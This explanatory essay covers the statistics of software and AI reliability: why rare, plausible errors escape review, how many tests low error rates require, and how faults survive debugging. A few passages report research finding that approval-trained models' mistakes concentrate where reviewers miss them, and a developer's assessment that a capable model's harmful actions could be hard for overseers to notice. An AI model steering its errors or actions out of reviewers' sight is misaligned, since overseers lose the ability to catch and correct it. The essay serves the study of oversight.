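# Why rare and plausible errors defeat testing more than frequent obvious ones

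## The claim and the arithmetic behind it

Organisations that rely on an automated system usually test it before release and then have people or other programs review some of its output. Both checks work best on errors that are common, occur where someone expects them and look wrong. As a system improves, its remaining errors may become rarer, more scattered and more convincing. Some engineers and AI researchers therefore argue that the errors missed by checking can do more harm in a more accurate system than in the less accurate one it replaced.

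Suppose a company can choose between two programs that read invoices and enter the amounts into its accounts. The older program reads printed invoices correctly but gets half of the handwritten ones wrong, often entering amounts that no supplier would charge. The staff know this, so someone checks the handwritten invoices. The newer program gets one invoice in a hundred wrong. The error can occur on a printed or a handwritten invoice, and the wrong amount is usually a real figure from the wrong line, such as the subtotal before tax. The newer program is better by any ordinary score, but it is much less clear which program leaves more wrong payments in the books.

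In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues draw on practice in aviation and nuclear power to argue that, in principle, failures people can expect are preferable to rare ones that come without warning. They also note that an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself) can get the same accuracy score whether it fails on a known set of tasks or at random. In *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), OpenAI had already reported that ChatGPT's mistakes were becoming subtler as its accuracy rose, and that its human raters could find them hard to spot.

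### Terms

The error rate, p, is the share of a system's outputs that are wrong. The miss rate, m, is the share of those errors that a checker fails to notice. An escaped error is one that passes every check and reaches use. The grader is the person, program or model that decides whether an output is correct in a test, and graders have miss rates too.

Engineers call a defect in a system a fault, and each wrong output a failure. A rule that picks the wrong line when an invoice shows two totals is a fault. A single fault may cause thousands of failures or none, depending on how often the inputs that trigger it arrive. The error rate therefore depends on both the system and its deployment distribution, the mix of inputs it receives in real use. If handwritten invoices went from a tenth of the company's post to a fifth, the older program's error rate would double even though the program hadn't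 changed.

A predictable error falls in a class of inputs that a checker can name in advance, such as handwritten invoices. A plausible error is a wrong output that looks right to whoever checks it. An error can be hard to predict without being plausible. Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, observed that human errors cluster at the edges of what a person knows and often come with an admission of ignorance, whereas the language models of the time erred at seemingly random points and with undiminished confidence. One of their examples, advice to put glue on pizza, was unpredictable but hardly plausible. Anyone who looked at that output would catch the error, but it is hard to know in advance which outputs to check.

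### The formula and the break-even condition

If a system has N uses and an escaped error costs c on average, then

expected harm from escaped errors = N × p × m × c

The system makes N × p errors, a fraction m of them escape, and each of those costs c. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, a paper on institutions that receive more AI-written submissions than they can review, also counts undetected errors as volume times error probability times the chance of non-detection. The cost term may be unreliable, because an average cost depends largely on a handful of events if the severity of failures is heavy-tailed. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes agents' failures this way, with most failures benign and a few catastrophic. An organisation may not yet have seen any of the catastrophic ones.

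Now hold N and c fixed and replace an old system, with rates p₁ and m₁, by a new one with p₂ and m₂. More errors escape from the new system exactly when p₂ × m₂ is greater than p₁ × m₁, or, rearranged, when

m₂ / m₁ > p₁ / p₂

More errors get through only if the miss rate grows by a larger factor than the error rate falls. The miss rate cannot exceed 100%, so its growth is limited. If reviewers missed half of the old system's errors, the miss rate can at most double, and if the new system makes fewer than half as many errors, fewer will get through. The paradox can therefore occur only when reviewers were catching the old system's errors well.

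### The invoices, worked through

Suppose the company receives 10,000 invoices, of which 1,000 are handwritten. The older program gets 500 wrong, all of them handwritten. Reviewers have time to check 1,000 invoices, so they check the handwritten ones, catching 475 of the errors (95%) and missing 25. The error rate p is 500 out of 10,000, or 5%, and the miss rate m is 25 out of 500, also 5%.

The newer program gets 100 wrong, spread evenly over all 10,000. Whichever 1,000 the reviewers check, they see about 10 errors, and because the wrong amounts look right, they catch only 6. The other 94 escape. The error rate has fallen fivefold, but the miss rate has risen almost nineteenfold, from 5% to 94%, so the number of escaped errors has nearly quadrupled.

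If reviewers miss 94% of the newer program's errors, it leaves as many errors undetected as the older one when 10,000 × p × 0.94 = 25. This gives an error rate of about 0.27%, or roughly 27 errors in 10,000 invoices. Below that rate, the newer program leaves fewer errors undetected, even though reviewers still miss 94% of them.

The office would have trouble noticing any of this, because its log would show 475 corrections under the older program and 6 under the newer one. Naito notes more generally that institutions respond only to the errors they detect, so the count they act on can fall while undetected errors increase.

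The example combines two changes, scatter and plausibility, and it helps to pull them apart. Here is what happens to the newer program's 100 errors under each combination, with 1,000 checks throughout:

| Where the 100 errors fall | Reviewers catch 95% of errors they meet | Reviewers catch 60% |
|---|---|---|
| All on handwritten invoices | 5 escape | 40 escape |
| Spread over all invoices | about 90 escape | 94 escape |

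Either change alone pushes escapes above the older program's 25, but scatter accounts for most of the increase. Better-trained reviewers would barely help with scattered errors unless they also checked many more invoices. At a 95% catch rate, they would need to check about 7,900 of the 10,000 invoices to bring escapes down to 25.

A system can make its errors more predictable by signalling when it is unsure. In a model of review in regulated firms, *The Checking Problem* (2026) found that reviewers had no basis for checking less than 100% of a tool's output if it gave no confidence signal. Requiring the tool to cite sources and state its confidence cut the share they had to check to 49%, and errors stayed within the tolerance on fresh data in 17 of 20 configurations. Accuracy may be a poor guide to how much review a system needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an evaluation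 in which two systems 0.3 percentage points apart in accuracy needed human review of 39.2% and 29.6% of their work to reach the same reliability target.

### What could push the miss rate up

The invoice example fixes the reviewers' effort, but real reviewers adjust it. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, works out what a sensible reviewer would do. Suppose that finding a defect takes κ minutes on average, at a constant rate per minute, that repairing it costs R minutes, and that an escaped defect costs C minutes later on. Another minute of checking finds a defect with probability p × m / κ, and each find saves C − R minutes. The reviewer should stop when the expected saving from one more minute falls to one minute, which happens when

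p × m = κ / (C − R)

The left-hand side is the rate of escaped errors, and the right-hand side does not contain the error rate. With Lijo's illustrative numbers (κ = 5, R = 10, C = 600), escapes settle at about 0.85% of outputs. When the system's error rate falls from 5% to 1%, the reviewer cuts checking from about nine minutes an item to under one. The miss rate then rises fivefold, which exactly cancels the improvement, so the reviewer saves time but just as many errors escape. Escapes start to fall only when the error rate drops below 0.85%, where checking is no longer worthwhile.

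This reviewer is at the break-even point, where fairly small changes can alter which system lets more errors through. If the reviewer stops at the first defect instead of reading the whole item, Lijo calculates that escapes rise from 0.60% at a 30% error rate to 0.84% at 2%, so the better system lets slightly more through. Misplaced trust has a larger effect. Lijo had an AI reviewer check financial briefs, 30% of which contained a wrong figure. No wrong figure escaped when the instructions gave the true rate. When they gave 3%, the reviewer checked nothing in 29 of 40 briefs, and a wrong figure escaped in 22.5% of the 40. The experiment used one AI model with the costs of checking written into its instructions, so it is weak evidence about people. It is also evidence only about effort, because every error that escaped did so when the reviewer hadn't looked at any line that would have exposed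 it.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) also argue, in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, that when developers train a system on human approval, its remaining mistakes concentrate among those reviewers are least likely to catch. They add that AI mistakes may not resemble the human ones reviewers know, though they grant that many current errors are still fairly easy to catch. Using another model as the reviewer may not solve the problem. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, so a model grader would miss some of the errors it is meant to catch.

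Selection alone, however, cannot increase the total number of errors that escape. In the older program, reviewers caught 475 of 500 errors and missed 25. If an update removed 400 of the errors they caught and changed nothing else, the miss rate would rise from 5% to 25%, but 25 errors would still escape. The total can rise only if new errors appear, reviewers check less or in the wrong places, or people use the system more.

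### Three versions of the claim

The most modest claim is that rare errors are harder to measure. A random sample of 1,000 invoices contains about 50 of the older program's errors and only 10 of the newer one's, so the estimate of the newer program's error rate is less precise relative to its size. Grading mistakes also distort the results more when errors are rare. In 10,000 of the newer program's invoices, a grader who wrongly rejects 1% of correct entries would report 99 false errors alongside 100 real ones. Sampling theory and some knowledge of the grader are enough to establish this claim, but it implies nothing about harm, since a very safe system can also be very hard to measure.

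A stronger version of the claim is that reviewers miss a larger share of the errors. To test it, someone has to find out which errors reviewers missed, either by planting errors or by independently auditing the finished work, and then compare miss rates for the old and new systems with the same reviewers and the same amount of time. Experiments on people looking for rare or convincing errors provide part of this evidence.

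The strongest version of the claim is that total harm rises. Testing it requires measuring all four terms of the formula for both systems in the same line of work, which hardly anyone has done. The closest a developer has come to endorsing it is a judgement about one model. Anthropic described Claude Mythos Preview, which it gave to a limited group of customers in April 2026, as its best-aligned model yet and also as probably its greatest alignment-related risk. The company compared it to a seasoned mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but takes clients on more dangerous climbs. Its reasons fit the formula quite well. A more capable model can do more damage when it does act badly (c), its methods are harder for a casual observer to follow (m), and users tend to watch it less closely (also m). The companion report, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), put the overall risk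 at "very low, but higher than for previous models". Both documents concern actions that go against what users or developers want, and the risk report explicitly excludes honest mistakes, so they support the form of the argument more than its application to ordinary errors.

Harm can also rise because N grows. Naito notes that failures increase whenever volume grows faster than the error rate falls, and cites patent applications in Japan. These reached 82,188 in December 2025, about 2.7 times the previous month's figure, and the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting. That growth would cancel a 2.7-fold reduction in the error rate. But growth in volume is separate from errors becoming harder to find, and the extra uses presumably bring extra benefits too.

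### The case for the more accurate system

Fewer errors usually mean less harm. If nobody checks, every error escapes, so the newer invoice program lets through 100 errors and the older one 500. Reviewers would have to check about 850 of the 1,000 handwritten invoices before the older program let fewer errors through. The example also depends on the newer program making 90 errors on printed invoices, where the older one made none. An improvement that only removed errors could not increase harm unless people responded by checking less or using the program more.

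In the Google DeepMind paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) expect testing and other standard safety engineering to work about as well on honest AI mistakes as on human ones, and they list better capabilities among the remedies. But they are discussing harm on the scale of humanity, which is a very high bar, and testing works less well on rare errors. They also propose keeping systems out of situations with extreme stakes, verifying actions before they take effect, and deploying in stages, all of which depend less on finding errors beforehand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is more guarded, accepting that current techniques can reduce failure rates but tracing many of the remaining risks to the difficulty of predicting and monitoring what AI systems do.

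An organisation can also use both systems. If the company kept the older program for printed invoices and used the newer one for handwritten ones, it could expect about 10 errors, all among the 1,000 invoices its reviewers have time to check. Even if the reviewers caught just 60% of those errors, they would miss only about 4.

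## Statistical theory: how many tests a low error rate requires

The invoice example assumed that both programs' error rates were known. A real company would have to estimate them by testing each program on a sample of invoices. Statisticians and reliability engineers worked out long ago how many tests this takes, mostly for drugs, aircraft and nuclear reactors. Their calculations don't depend on how the system works internally, so they apply to any software.

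### The rule of three

Suppose a system has error rate p and someone runs it on n inputs. Each output has a 1 − p chance of being right. If the tests are independent, meaning that the result of one does not change the odds on the next, these chances multiply. The probability of failure-free testing, a run with no failures at all, is then

(1 − p)ⁿ

A program that gets 1% of invoices wrong has a 37% chance of processing 100 without a mistake, but only a 5% chance of processing 300 without one. Passing 100 tests in a row is therefore weak evidence that a program's error rate is below 1%, while passing 300 is fairly good evidence.

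To turn this into a bound, find the error rate at which a clean run would have just a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, which leaves

p ≈ 3 / n

After n tests with no errors, the 95% upper confidence bound on the error rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting*, a study of a painkiller, used this rule for a planned group of 1,250 patients. If none of them had liver trouble, the investigators could be 95% confident that the true rate was below 2.4 per 1,000. For 99% confidence, the bound is about 4.6/n.

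The upper bound may be far above the true rate. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that regulators want drug companies to apply the rule to some side effects found only after the drug went on sale, which can make those effects look more common than they are.

The ceiling also depends only on the number of tests. A system that fails once in 10,000 uses and one that fails once in a million will both probably pass 3,000 tests without a failure, and in both cases the tester can claim only that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. In a service with a million uses a day, that claim allows anything from zero to 1,000 errors a day.

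### Thousands of tests for a reactor

Nuclear engineers have applied this arithmetic to protection software, which has to shut a reactor down when its sensors show danger. Each such occasion is called a demand. Littlewood and Wright (1997) describe, in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, a utility that volunteered to run 5,000 simulated demands to show that its software failed on fewer than 1 in 1,000. For 99% confidence, the software had to handle 4,603 demands without a failure. Littlewood (2000) calculates in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that a target of 1 in 10,000 would take about 46,000.

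That factor of ten mattered at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. According to *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011), the software in its main protection system was originally allowed to fail on no more than 1 demand in 10,000, but the industry's experts could not agree that the evidence supported this figure. A review of the whole plant then found that 1 in 1,000 would be enough, partly because the plant could rely more on a simpler backup system. Regulators accepted the revised figure on qualitative evidence, such as the quality of the development process, and the statistical tests that supported it came after the reactor was licensed.

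If the software fails on one demand, the total number of demands needed for the same 99% confidence rises from 4,603 to 6,636. A regulator would not license software with a known fault, so engineers would fix it and start testing again. Littlewood and Wright warn against setting the same test each time, since any system tested often enough will eventually pass. Their Bayesian version of the rule instead takes the earlier failure into account. If the software fails on the 1,000th demand, the repaired version must complete a further 5,635 demands without a failure.

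For a fixed target, though, a better system is easier to approve. Software that fails on 1 demand in 1,000 has a 1% chance of passing the 4,603-demand test. At 1 in 10,000 the chance is 63%, and at 1 in 100,000 about 95%. A better system requires more tests only if people want to measure its new failure rate, or if they set a stricter target because they plan to use it more or trust it with more.

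### A million years for an aircraft

Civil aviation has such a target, usually fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation (10⁻⁹ per hour). Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, point out that even at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

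Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, worked out at NASA what it would take to test for a similar figure, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ per 10-hour mission. If the failure rate is constant, the mean time to failure is 10 hours divided by 10⁻⁹, or 10¹⁰ hours. Running several copies at once divides the wait for the first failure by the number of copies:

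| Copies on test | Expected time to the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

Even these times are too short, because one failure gives only a rough estimate of the rate. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that the rate is this low would take about three times as long, with no failures during the test.

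Tests that run faster than real time can help, but only for systems that receive few inputs. Butler and Finelli calculate that if each test takes a tenth of a second, a system with ten inputs a second would still need 1.14 million years of testing, whereas one with a single input a day would need 1.32 years. They add that slower systems usually take longer over each input, and that someone has to work out whether each answer was right. Their calculations also indicate that extrapolating from a program's improvement during debugging would not be enough.

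Another approach is to build several versions of the program and use the majority output. If three versions each fail independently on one input in a million, at least two will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But confirming that they fail independently requires measuring very rare joint failures. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, each version fails with probability 10⁻⁵ per hour, so independent versions should fail together at a rate of around 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. If the real rate were 10⁻⁷, hundreds of times higher, a century of testing would most likely not reveal it. They cite an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than would be expected if the versions failed independently.

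### An even chance of lasting as long again

A confidence bound puts an upper limit on the error rate, but the user of a system usually wants to know whether it will run for the next month without failing. Littlewood and Strigini answer that question with Bayesian inference. An assessor starts with a prior (how likely they think each possible failure rate is) and updates it using the test results.

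Let λ be the failure rate per hour. A system with rate λ survives t hours with probability e^(−λt), which is the continuous version of (1 − p)ⁿ. Suppose the assessor starts out treating every value of λ as equally plausible. After t₀ hours without a failure, the assessor's beliefs about λ have the density t₀ × e^(−λt₀), so low rates are now more plausible than high ones. Averaging the chance of survival over those beliefs gives

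P(no failure in the next t hours) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, this is one half. A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has an even chance of running for another 1,000 without failing. For a 99% chance, the period ahead can be only about a hundredth of the period already completed. Littlewood and Wright get a matching result for the reactor, where 4,602 demands without a failure justify 99% confidence that the next 46 will also be free of failures.

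The even chance depends on what the assessor believes before testing, and Littlewood and Strigini concede that the initial belief they assume is not very realistic. Under a common alternative that gives more weight to low failure rates, the chance is about 71%. But no reasonable way of expressing initial ignorance makes 1,000 failure-free hours evidence for a billion failure-free hours.

### What earlier evidence can add

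An assessor can include existing knowledge about a system in the prior. For example, the developers may have built similar systems before, or proved parts of the design correct. This can justify stronger claims than testing alone, but most of the confidence comes from the earlier evidence. Littlewood and Strigini consider an assessor who has seen 1,000 hours of testing without a failure and gives the system a 50% chance of lasting a million hours. In one of their worked cases, that assessor must have put the chance at about 46% before the testing began, so the 1,000 hours added about four percentage points.

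A good track record may not support so strong a prior. If a development method has met its target in all n previous projects, and the assessor knew nothing about it beforehand, the chance that it will succeed next time is (n + 1) / (n + 2). After ten successes in ten projects, that chance is 92%, which leaves an 8% chance that the next product will miss the target. Even this holds only if the new product resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini know of no convincing way to measure resemblance between pieces of software.

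A further problem is that experts can rarely describe a whole spread of beliefs. They may be able to say only something like "I'm 99% sure that this fails on fewer than 1 demand in 2,000". Conservative Bayesian inference, which Bishop and colleagues introduced, takes that one statement and looks for the most pessimistic prior that fits it. Before any testing, the pessimist puts the 99% at exactly 1 in 2,000 and the remaining 1% on a system that always fails. The chance of failure on the next demand is then

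0.99 × 0.0005 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.010495

That is about 1 in 95, about twenty times the rate the expert was 99% sure of. Almost all of it comes from the remaining 1% of doubt.

After 50 tests without a failure, the figure drops to 0.000573. The drop is large because a system that always fails, or fails one time in five, could hardly have passed all 50. Further tests help very little, because the figure never falls below 0.0005 however many the system passes. This limit exists because the expert said nothing about how far below 1 in 2,000 the true rate might be.

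The floor disappears if the expert gives some probability, however small, to the system having no faults. Each test passed without a failure then raises that probability. Bishop and colleagues think an expert could defend such a belief about a simple program with a simple design and some formal proof of correctness. They contrast this with a system too complex to be free of faults, where the expert would have to estimate the probability that its failure rate is extremely small. Experts are bad at judging such extremes.

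### Comparing two good models

Someone choosing between two models may not need either error rate exactly, only to know which is lower. This also gets harder as both improve. The standard formula for the number of tests per model is

n ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 7.85 comes from two conventional choices: 5% significance (a 5% risk of announcing a difference when there is none) and 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting a difference that is real). For a new model that makes half as many errors as the old one, the formula gives:

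| Error rates | Tests per model | Errors expected |
|---|---|---|
| 10% and 5% | about 430 | 43 and 22 |
| 1% and 0.5% | about 4,700 | 47 and 23 |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | about 47,000 | 47 and 24 |
| 0.01% and 0.005% | about 470,000 | 47 and 24 |

The last column hardly changes. To confirm that one model errs half as often as another, a tester needs roughly 70 errors between them, and finding that many takes more tests as the models improve. With 5,000 tests per model, a tester could detect an improvement in the error rate from 1% to 0.5%. At error rates of 0.01% and 0.005%, the same number of tests would produce, on average, half an error from one model and a quarter of an error from the other.

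Detecting smaller improvements takes far more tests. Distinguishing a 1% error rate from a 0.9% one takes about 148,000 tests per model. Running both models on the same inputs reduces this number if they tend to fail on the same inputs, but helps little if their errors rarely coincide. Researchers have also tried to learn more from each test than whether the system passed or failed, which may reduce the number of tests needed.

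### When the grader makes mistakes

All these figures assume that the grader is always right. Suppose instead that it misses a share m of the errors. The tester then sees errors at the rate p × (1 − m), and a clean run puts a bound only on that product:

p × (1 − m) ≤ 3 / n, so p ≤ 3 / [n × (1 − m)]

If the grader misses 90% of errors, the tester needs ten times as many tests to establish the same bound, so the reactor's 4,603 demands would become about 46,000. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* similarly advises medical researchers to ask how thoroughly anyone looked for side effects before relying on a report that none occurred.

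Running ten times as many tests works only if the tester knows m. Ammann, Brilliant and Knight (1992), in *The Effect of Imperfect Error Detection on Reliability Assessment*, found that unnoticed failures make the usual confidence level too optimistic, and that more testing cannot always raise it to the desired level. Suppose, for example, there is a 5% chance that the grader cannot detect the one kind of error the system makes. Such a grader would pass every test, so no number of clean results can lower that 5%.

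Plausible errors can therefore distort a comparison as well as a bound. If the invoice reviewers, who catch 95% of the older program's errors and 60% of the newer one's, graded a random sample from each program, they would on average measure error rates of 4.75% and 0.6% instead of 5% and 1%. The newer program would seem to make about an eighth as many errors as the older one, when it really makes a fifth as many.

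False alarms add to the trouble. Take a grader that catches 90% of errors and wrongly flags 2% of correct outputs, and give it 100,000 outputs from each of two systems:

| True error rate | Errors flagged | Correct outputs flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9,000 | 1,800 | 83% |
| 0.1% | 90 | 1,998 | 4% |

The grader is equally good in both rows, but for the better system, a reviewer has to check about 23 flags to find each real error. The flag rate also understates the improvement, since it fell only from 10.8% to 2.1% while the true error rate fell a hundredfold.

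A tester who knew the false-flag rate could subtract it, but would have to know it very precisely. With the better system, a tester who believed the rate was 1.9% when it was really 2% would estimate an error rate of 0.21%, twice the true figure. It is safer to have someone recheck every flag, which removes the false alarms but doesn't find the errors that the grader missed.

### When the tests are not like real use

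The formulas also require test inputs to come from the deployment distribution, so that each kind of input is as likely in the test as in real use. *Guidelines for Statistical Testing* (Strigini and Littlewood, 1997), written for the European Space Agency, defines statistical testing by this property. Without it, a bound can be badly wrong. The older invoice program made no mistakes on printed invoices, but its error rate was 5% when handwritten ones were included. A company that tested it on 9,000 printed invoices would find no errors and calculate an upper bound of 0.03%, which is correct for printed invoices but too low by a factor of 150 for the full mix the company receives.

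A reactor's engineers can feasibly match the deployment distribution by listing the kinds of accident and simulating each in realistic proportions. This is harder when users can type anything, or when their habits change after release. Repairs also complicate testing because they can introduce new faults. Littlewood's cautious advice is therefore to treat the repaired program as a new one and count only the time it has run without failure since the last fix.

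Tests can lack independence without anyone noticing. If 3,000 test invoices come from ten suppliers, and the program either handles a supplier's layout or doesn't, the company has in effect run about ten tests. In the extreme case, where every test repeats the result of the first, a system with error rate p passes all of them with probability 1 − p, however many there are. A system with an error rate of 1 in 100 would then have a 99% chance of passing every test.

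*The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) examines what happens if an assessor merely suspects that test results are correlated. In its main example, the assessor gives a 5% chance to positive correlation, meaning that successes tend to follow successes. The usual calculation ignores this suspicion, and its confidence that the system meets its target approaches certainty as clean tests accumulate. A conservative calculation uses the worst case consistent with the assessor's beliefs. Its confidence also rises at first, but then levels off and eventually falls towards zero. After an extremely long clean run, an assessor reasoning this way finds it easier to believe that the tests were too easy, or that the grader was missing failures, than that the system is so good. Because this is a worst case, it does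 not mean that extra clean tests normally count against a system. Salako and Zhao also report preliminary results in which the two calculations agree much better if the assessor allows some chance that the software has no faults.

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) observe that cheaper computing lets engineers simulate far more tests than they could two decades before, so confidence depends more on whether the test equipment and the grader can be trusted. They also reject the fixed limits that other writers had attributed to them, such as 1 failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. They argue that the lowest error rate anyone can demonstrate depends on the system and on the evidence its developers can collect.

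## Software fault records: which errors survive testing

The calculations so far treat a program as fixed. In practice, engineers repair the faults that testing reveals and keep testing, so the mix of faults changes. Researchers have studied this process, called reliability growth, since the early 1970s, and their records show which faults disappear first and which remain.

### Frequent faults go first

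Each fault in a program has its own rate, meaning the chance that an input from real use triggers it. Suppose one fault affects 1 invoice in 100 and another affects 1 in 100,000. A company that tests 1,000 invoices will almost certainly find the common fault but has only a 1% chance of finding the rare one. If engineers repair whatever they find, the rare fault will probably be the one left in the program.

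Software faults can differ enormously in how often they appear. In 1984 Adams published an analysis of problem reports for nine IBM software products, sorting the faults into eight classes by how long a single user would wait, on average, for each to appear. The first two columns below give the figures for one product, as reproduced by Littlewood. The third comes from multiplying each class's share of the faults by its rate.

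| Average wait for the fault to appear | Share of faults | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 years | 34.2% | 0.7% |
| 1,580 years | 28.8% | 1.7% |
| 500 years | 17.8% | 3.4% |
| 158 years | 10.3% | 6.3% |
| 50 years | 5.0% | 9.6% |
| 16 years | 2.1% | 12.7% |
| 5 years | 1.2% | 23.1% |
| 19 months | 0.7% | 42.5% |

About a third of the faults, between 31% and 34% in each of the nine products, would each appear about once in 5,000 years of use. Fewer than 2% of the faults caused about two thirds of the failures. Statisticians call such a distribution of rates heavy-tailed, because a few extreme values account for much of the total.

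Now suppose that engineers repair every fault in this product perfectly, the first time it appears. Adams's figures then imply the following:

| Total use so far | Faults remaining | Failure rate (start = 100) | Share of failures from the rarest class |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100 | 0.7% |
| 1,000 months | 83% | 11 | 6% |
| 10,000 months | 49% | 2.3 | 25% |
| 100,000 months | 7% | 0.13 | 93% |

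Removing only 17% of the faults in the first 1,000 months eliminates 89% of the failures. After 10,000 months, about half the faults remain, but the program fails about 44 times less often than at the start. The rarest faults, which caused few of the failures at first, cause a growing share of those that remain.

Adams concluded that most of the benefit of installing fixes in advance came from a small number of high-rate faults found early in a product's life. Once a product had been used for some hundreds of months, the typical user would do better to wait until a fault caused trouble before installing its fix, since fixes can introduce new faults.

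### Diminishing returns

As testing goes on, engineers take longer to find each fault, and repairing it improves the program less. Littlewood illustrates the combined effect with debugging data from a command and control system. The times are in seconds of running time, and the expected time to the next failure comes from a statistical model.

| Failures so far | Total test time | Expected time to next failure | Ratio |
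|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6,380 | 289 | 22 |
| 70 | 16,186 | 438 | 37 |
| 100 | 42,015 | 776 | 54 |
| 130 | 74,364 | 1,054 | 70 |

Between the first row and the last, total test time grew nearly twelvefold, but the expected time between failures grew less than fourfold. Littlewood reports the same pattern in every data set that the Centre for Software Reliability in London had analysed. It isn't clear whether the failure rate eventually approaches zero or settles at a level where repairs introduce new faults as fast as they remove old ones.

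Butler and Finelli extend a similar curve to civil aviation standards, using an experiment in which Nagel and Skrivan recorded a program's failure probability per input after each repair. The probability fell from 98% to 0.26% between the first and third repairs, but only to 0.077% after three more. If the trend continued, the program would need 23 repairs to reach a failure probability of one in a billion per 10-hour flight, and finding the last fault would take about 340,000 years of testing at normal speed.

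### An upper limit on what the survivors contribute

In *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*, Bishop and Bloomfield calculate the highest failure rate a program could still have after a period of testing and repair. They assume that the mix of inputs stays the same, that engineers notice and correct each fault the first time it causes a failure, and that correcting one fault doesn't change how often the others cause failures.

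Take a fault with rate λ per test. It survives t tests with probability e^(−λt). If it survives, it adds λ to the program's failure rate, and if engineers have removed it, it adds nothing. Its expected contribution after t tests is therefore

λ × e^(−λt)

A frequent fault would cause many failures, but it has almost certainly gone. A very rare fault has almost certainly survived, but it seldom causes a failure. To find the worst rate in between, differentiate with respect to λ and set the result to zero:

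e^(−λt) − λt × e^(−λt) = 0, so λ = 1/t

The worst fault is thus one that testers would expect to meet once in the whole test. Putting λ = 1/t back into the formula gives a contribution of 1/(et), where e is about 2.718. No fault can be expected to contribute more than this, whatever its rate, so for a program that started with N faults

expected failure rate after t tests ≤ N / (et)

Here is what the formula gives for three faults after 10,000 tests:

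| Rate of the fault | Chance that it survives | Expected failures per million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | practically zero | practically zero |
| 1 in 10,000 | 37% | 37 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99% | 1 |

The middle fault is the worst of the three. If the program had a thousand faults of the rarest kind instead of one, however, they would be expected to cause 990 failures per million uses after testing, about 27 times as many as the middle fault. Testing would still cut the program's total failures from about 11,100 per million uses to about 1,030, but 96% of the remaining failures would come from faults that each occur only once in a million uses.

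Another 10,000 tests of this program would reveal about ten failures, nearly all from different faults, and repairing those faults would lower the failure rate by only about 3%. In the extreme case that Bishop and Bloomfield mention, a program has infinitely many infinitely small faults, and no amount of testing and repair would improve it.

The bound usually overstates the failure rate, because a program reaches it only if all its faults have the same, worst possible rate. For the 1,002 faults in the example, the bound is about 36,900 failures per million uses, 36 times the expected number. Bishop and Bloomfield calculate that the bound is about four times too high if the faults' rates span five orders of magnitude, with equal numbers of faults in each tenfold range.

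The ratio in Littlewood's table can also be used to estimate the minimum number of faults that remain. The ratio is the test time multiplied by the failure rate. Under the same assumptions, it cannot exceed N/e, where N is the initial number of faults. A ratio of 70 therefore implies that the command and control system started with at least 190 faults. If each of the 130 failures led to the removal of one fault, at least 60 were left.

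Bishop and Bloomfield compared the bound with several sets of records. In an experiment with 31 known faults, most times between failures were longer than the bound, and the one that fell far short came from a faulty repair. Telephone exchanges in the field sometimes ran more than ten times as long between failures as the bound, but did worse after engineers installed the equipment at new sites, where people probably used it differently. For the field data, they had to guess the total number of faults, N, usually by adding 50% to the number already known, so the agreement there is weaker evidence than it looks.

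The assumption that engineers notice every failure matters most for plausible errors. If they need d failures on average before they find and correct a fault, the bound becomes N × d / (et). A grader who misses 90% of failures needs about ten failures to notice one, which raises the bound tenfold. If a fault's wrong outputs always look right, engineers will never repair it, however often it occurs. Testing therefore removes faults in order of how often people notice the failures they cause, which may differ from how often those failures occur. Problem reports like those Adams used can't reveal this difference, because they contain only failures that somebody noticed.

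### Estimating failures that nobody has seen

To use the bound, an engineer has to know roughly how many faults the program started with. Another method needs no such figure and relies on the rarest things testers have already seen. According to The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing*, Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good developed it while breaking German naval ciphers in the Second World War. The Good–Turing estimate is

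chance that the next test shows something new ≈ kinds seen exactly once / number of tests

This works because the next test should be about as likely to show something new as a recorded test was to show something the others did not. A recorded test did so if its kind appears only once, so the share of such tests is the number of kinds seen once divided by the number of tests.

Suppose a company tests 10,000 invoices and finds 30 kinds of mistake, 12 of which occurred only once. The chance that the next invoice will produce a new kind of mistake is about 12 in 10,000, or 0.12%. The company can make this estimate without knowing how many kinds remain or how common each one is, but the estimate doesn't measure how much harm they would do.

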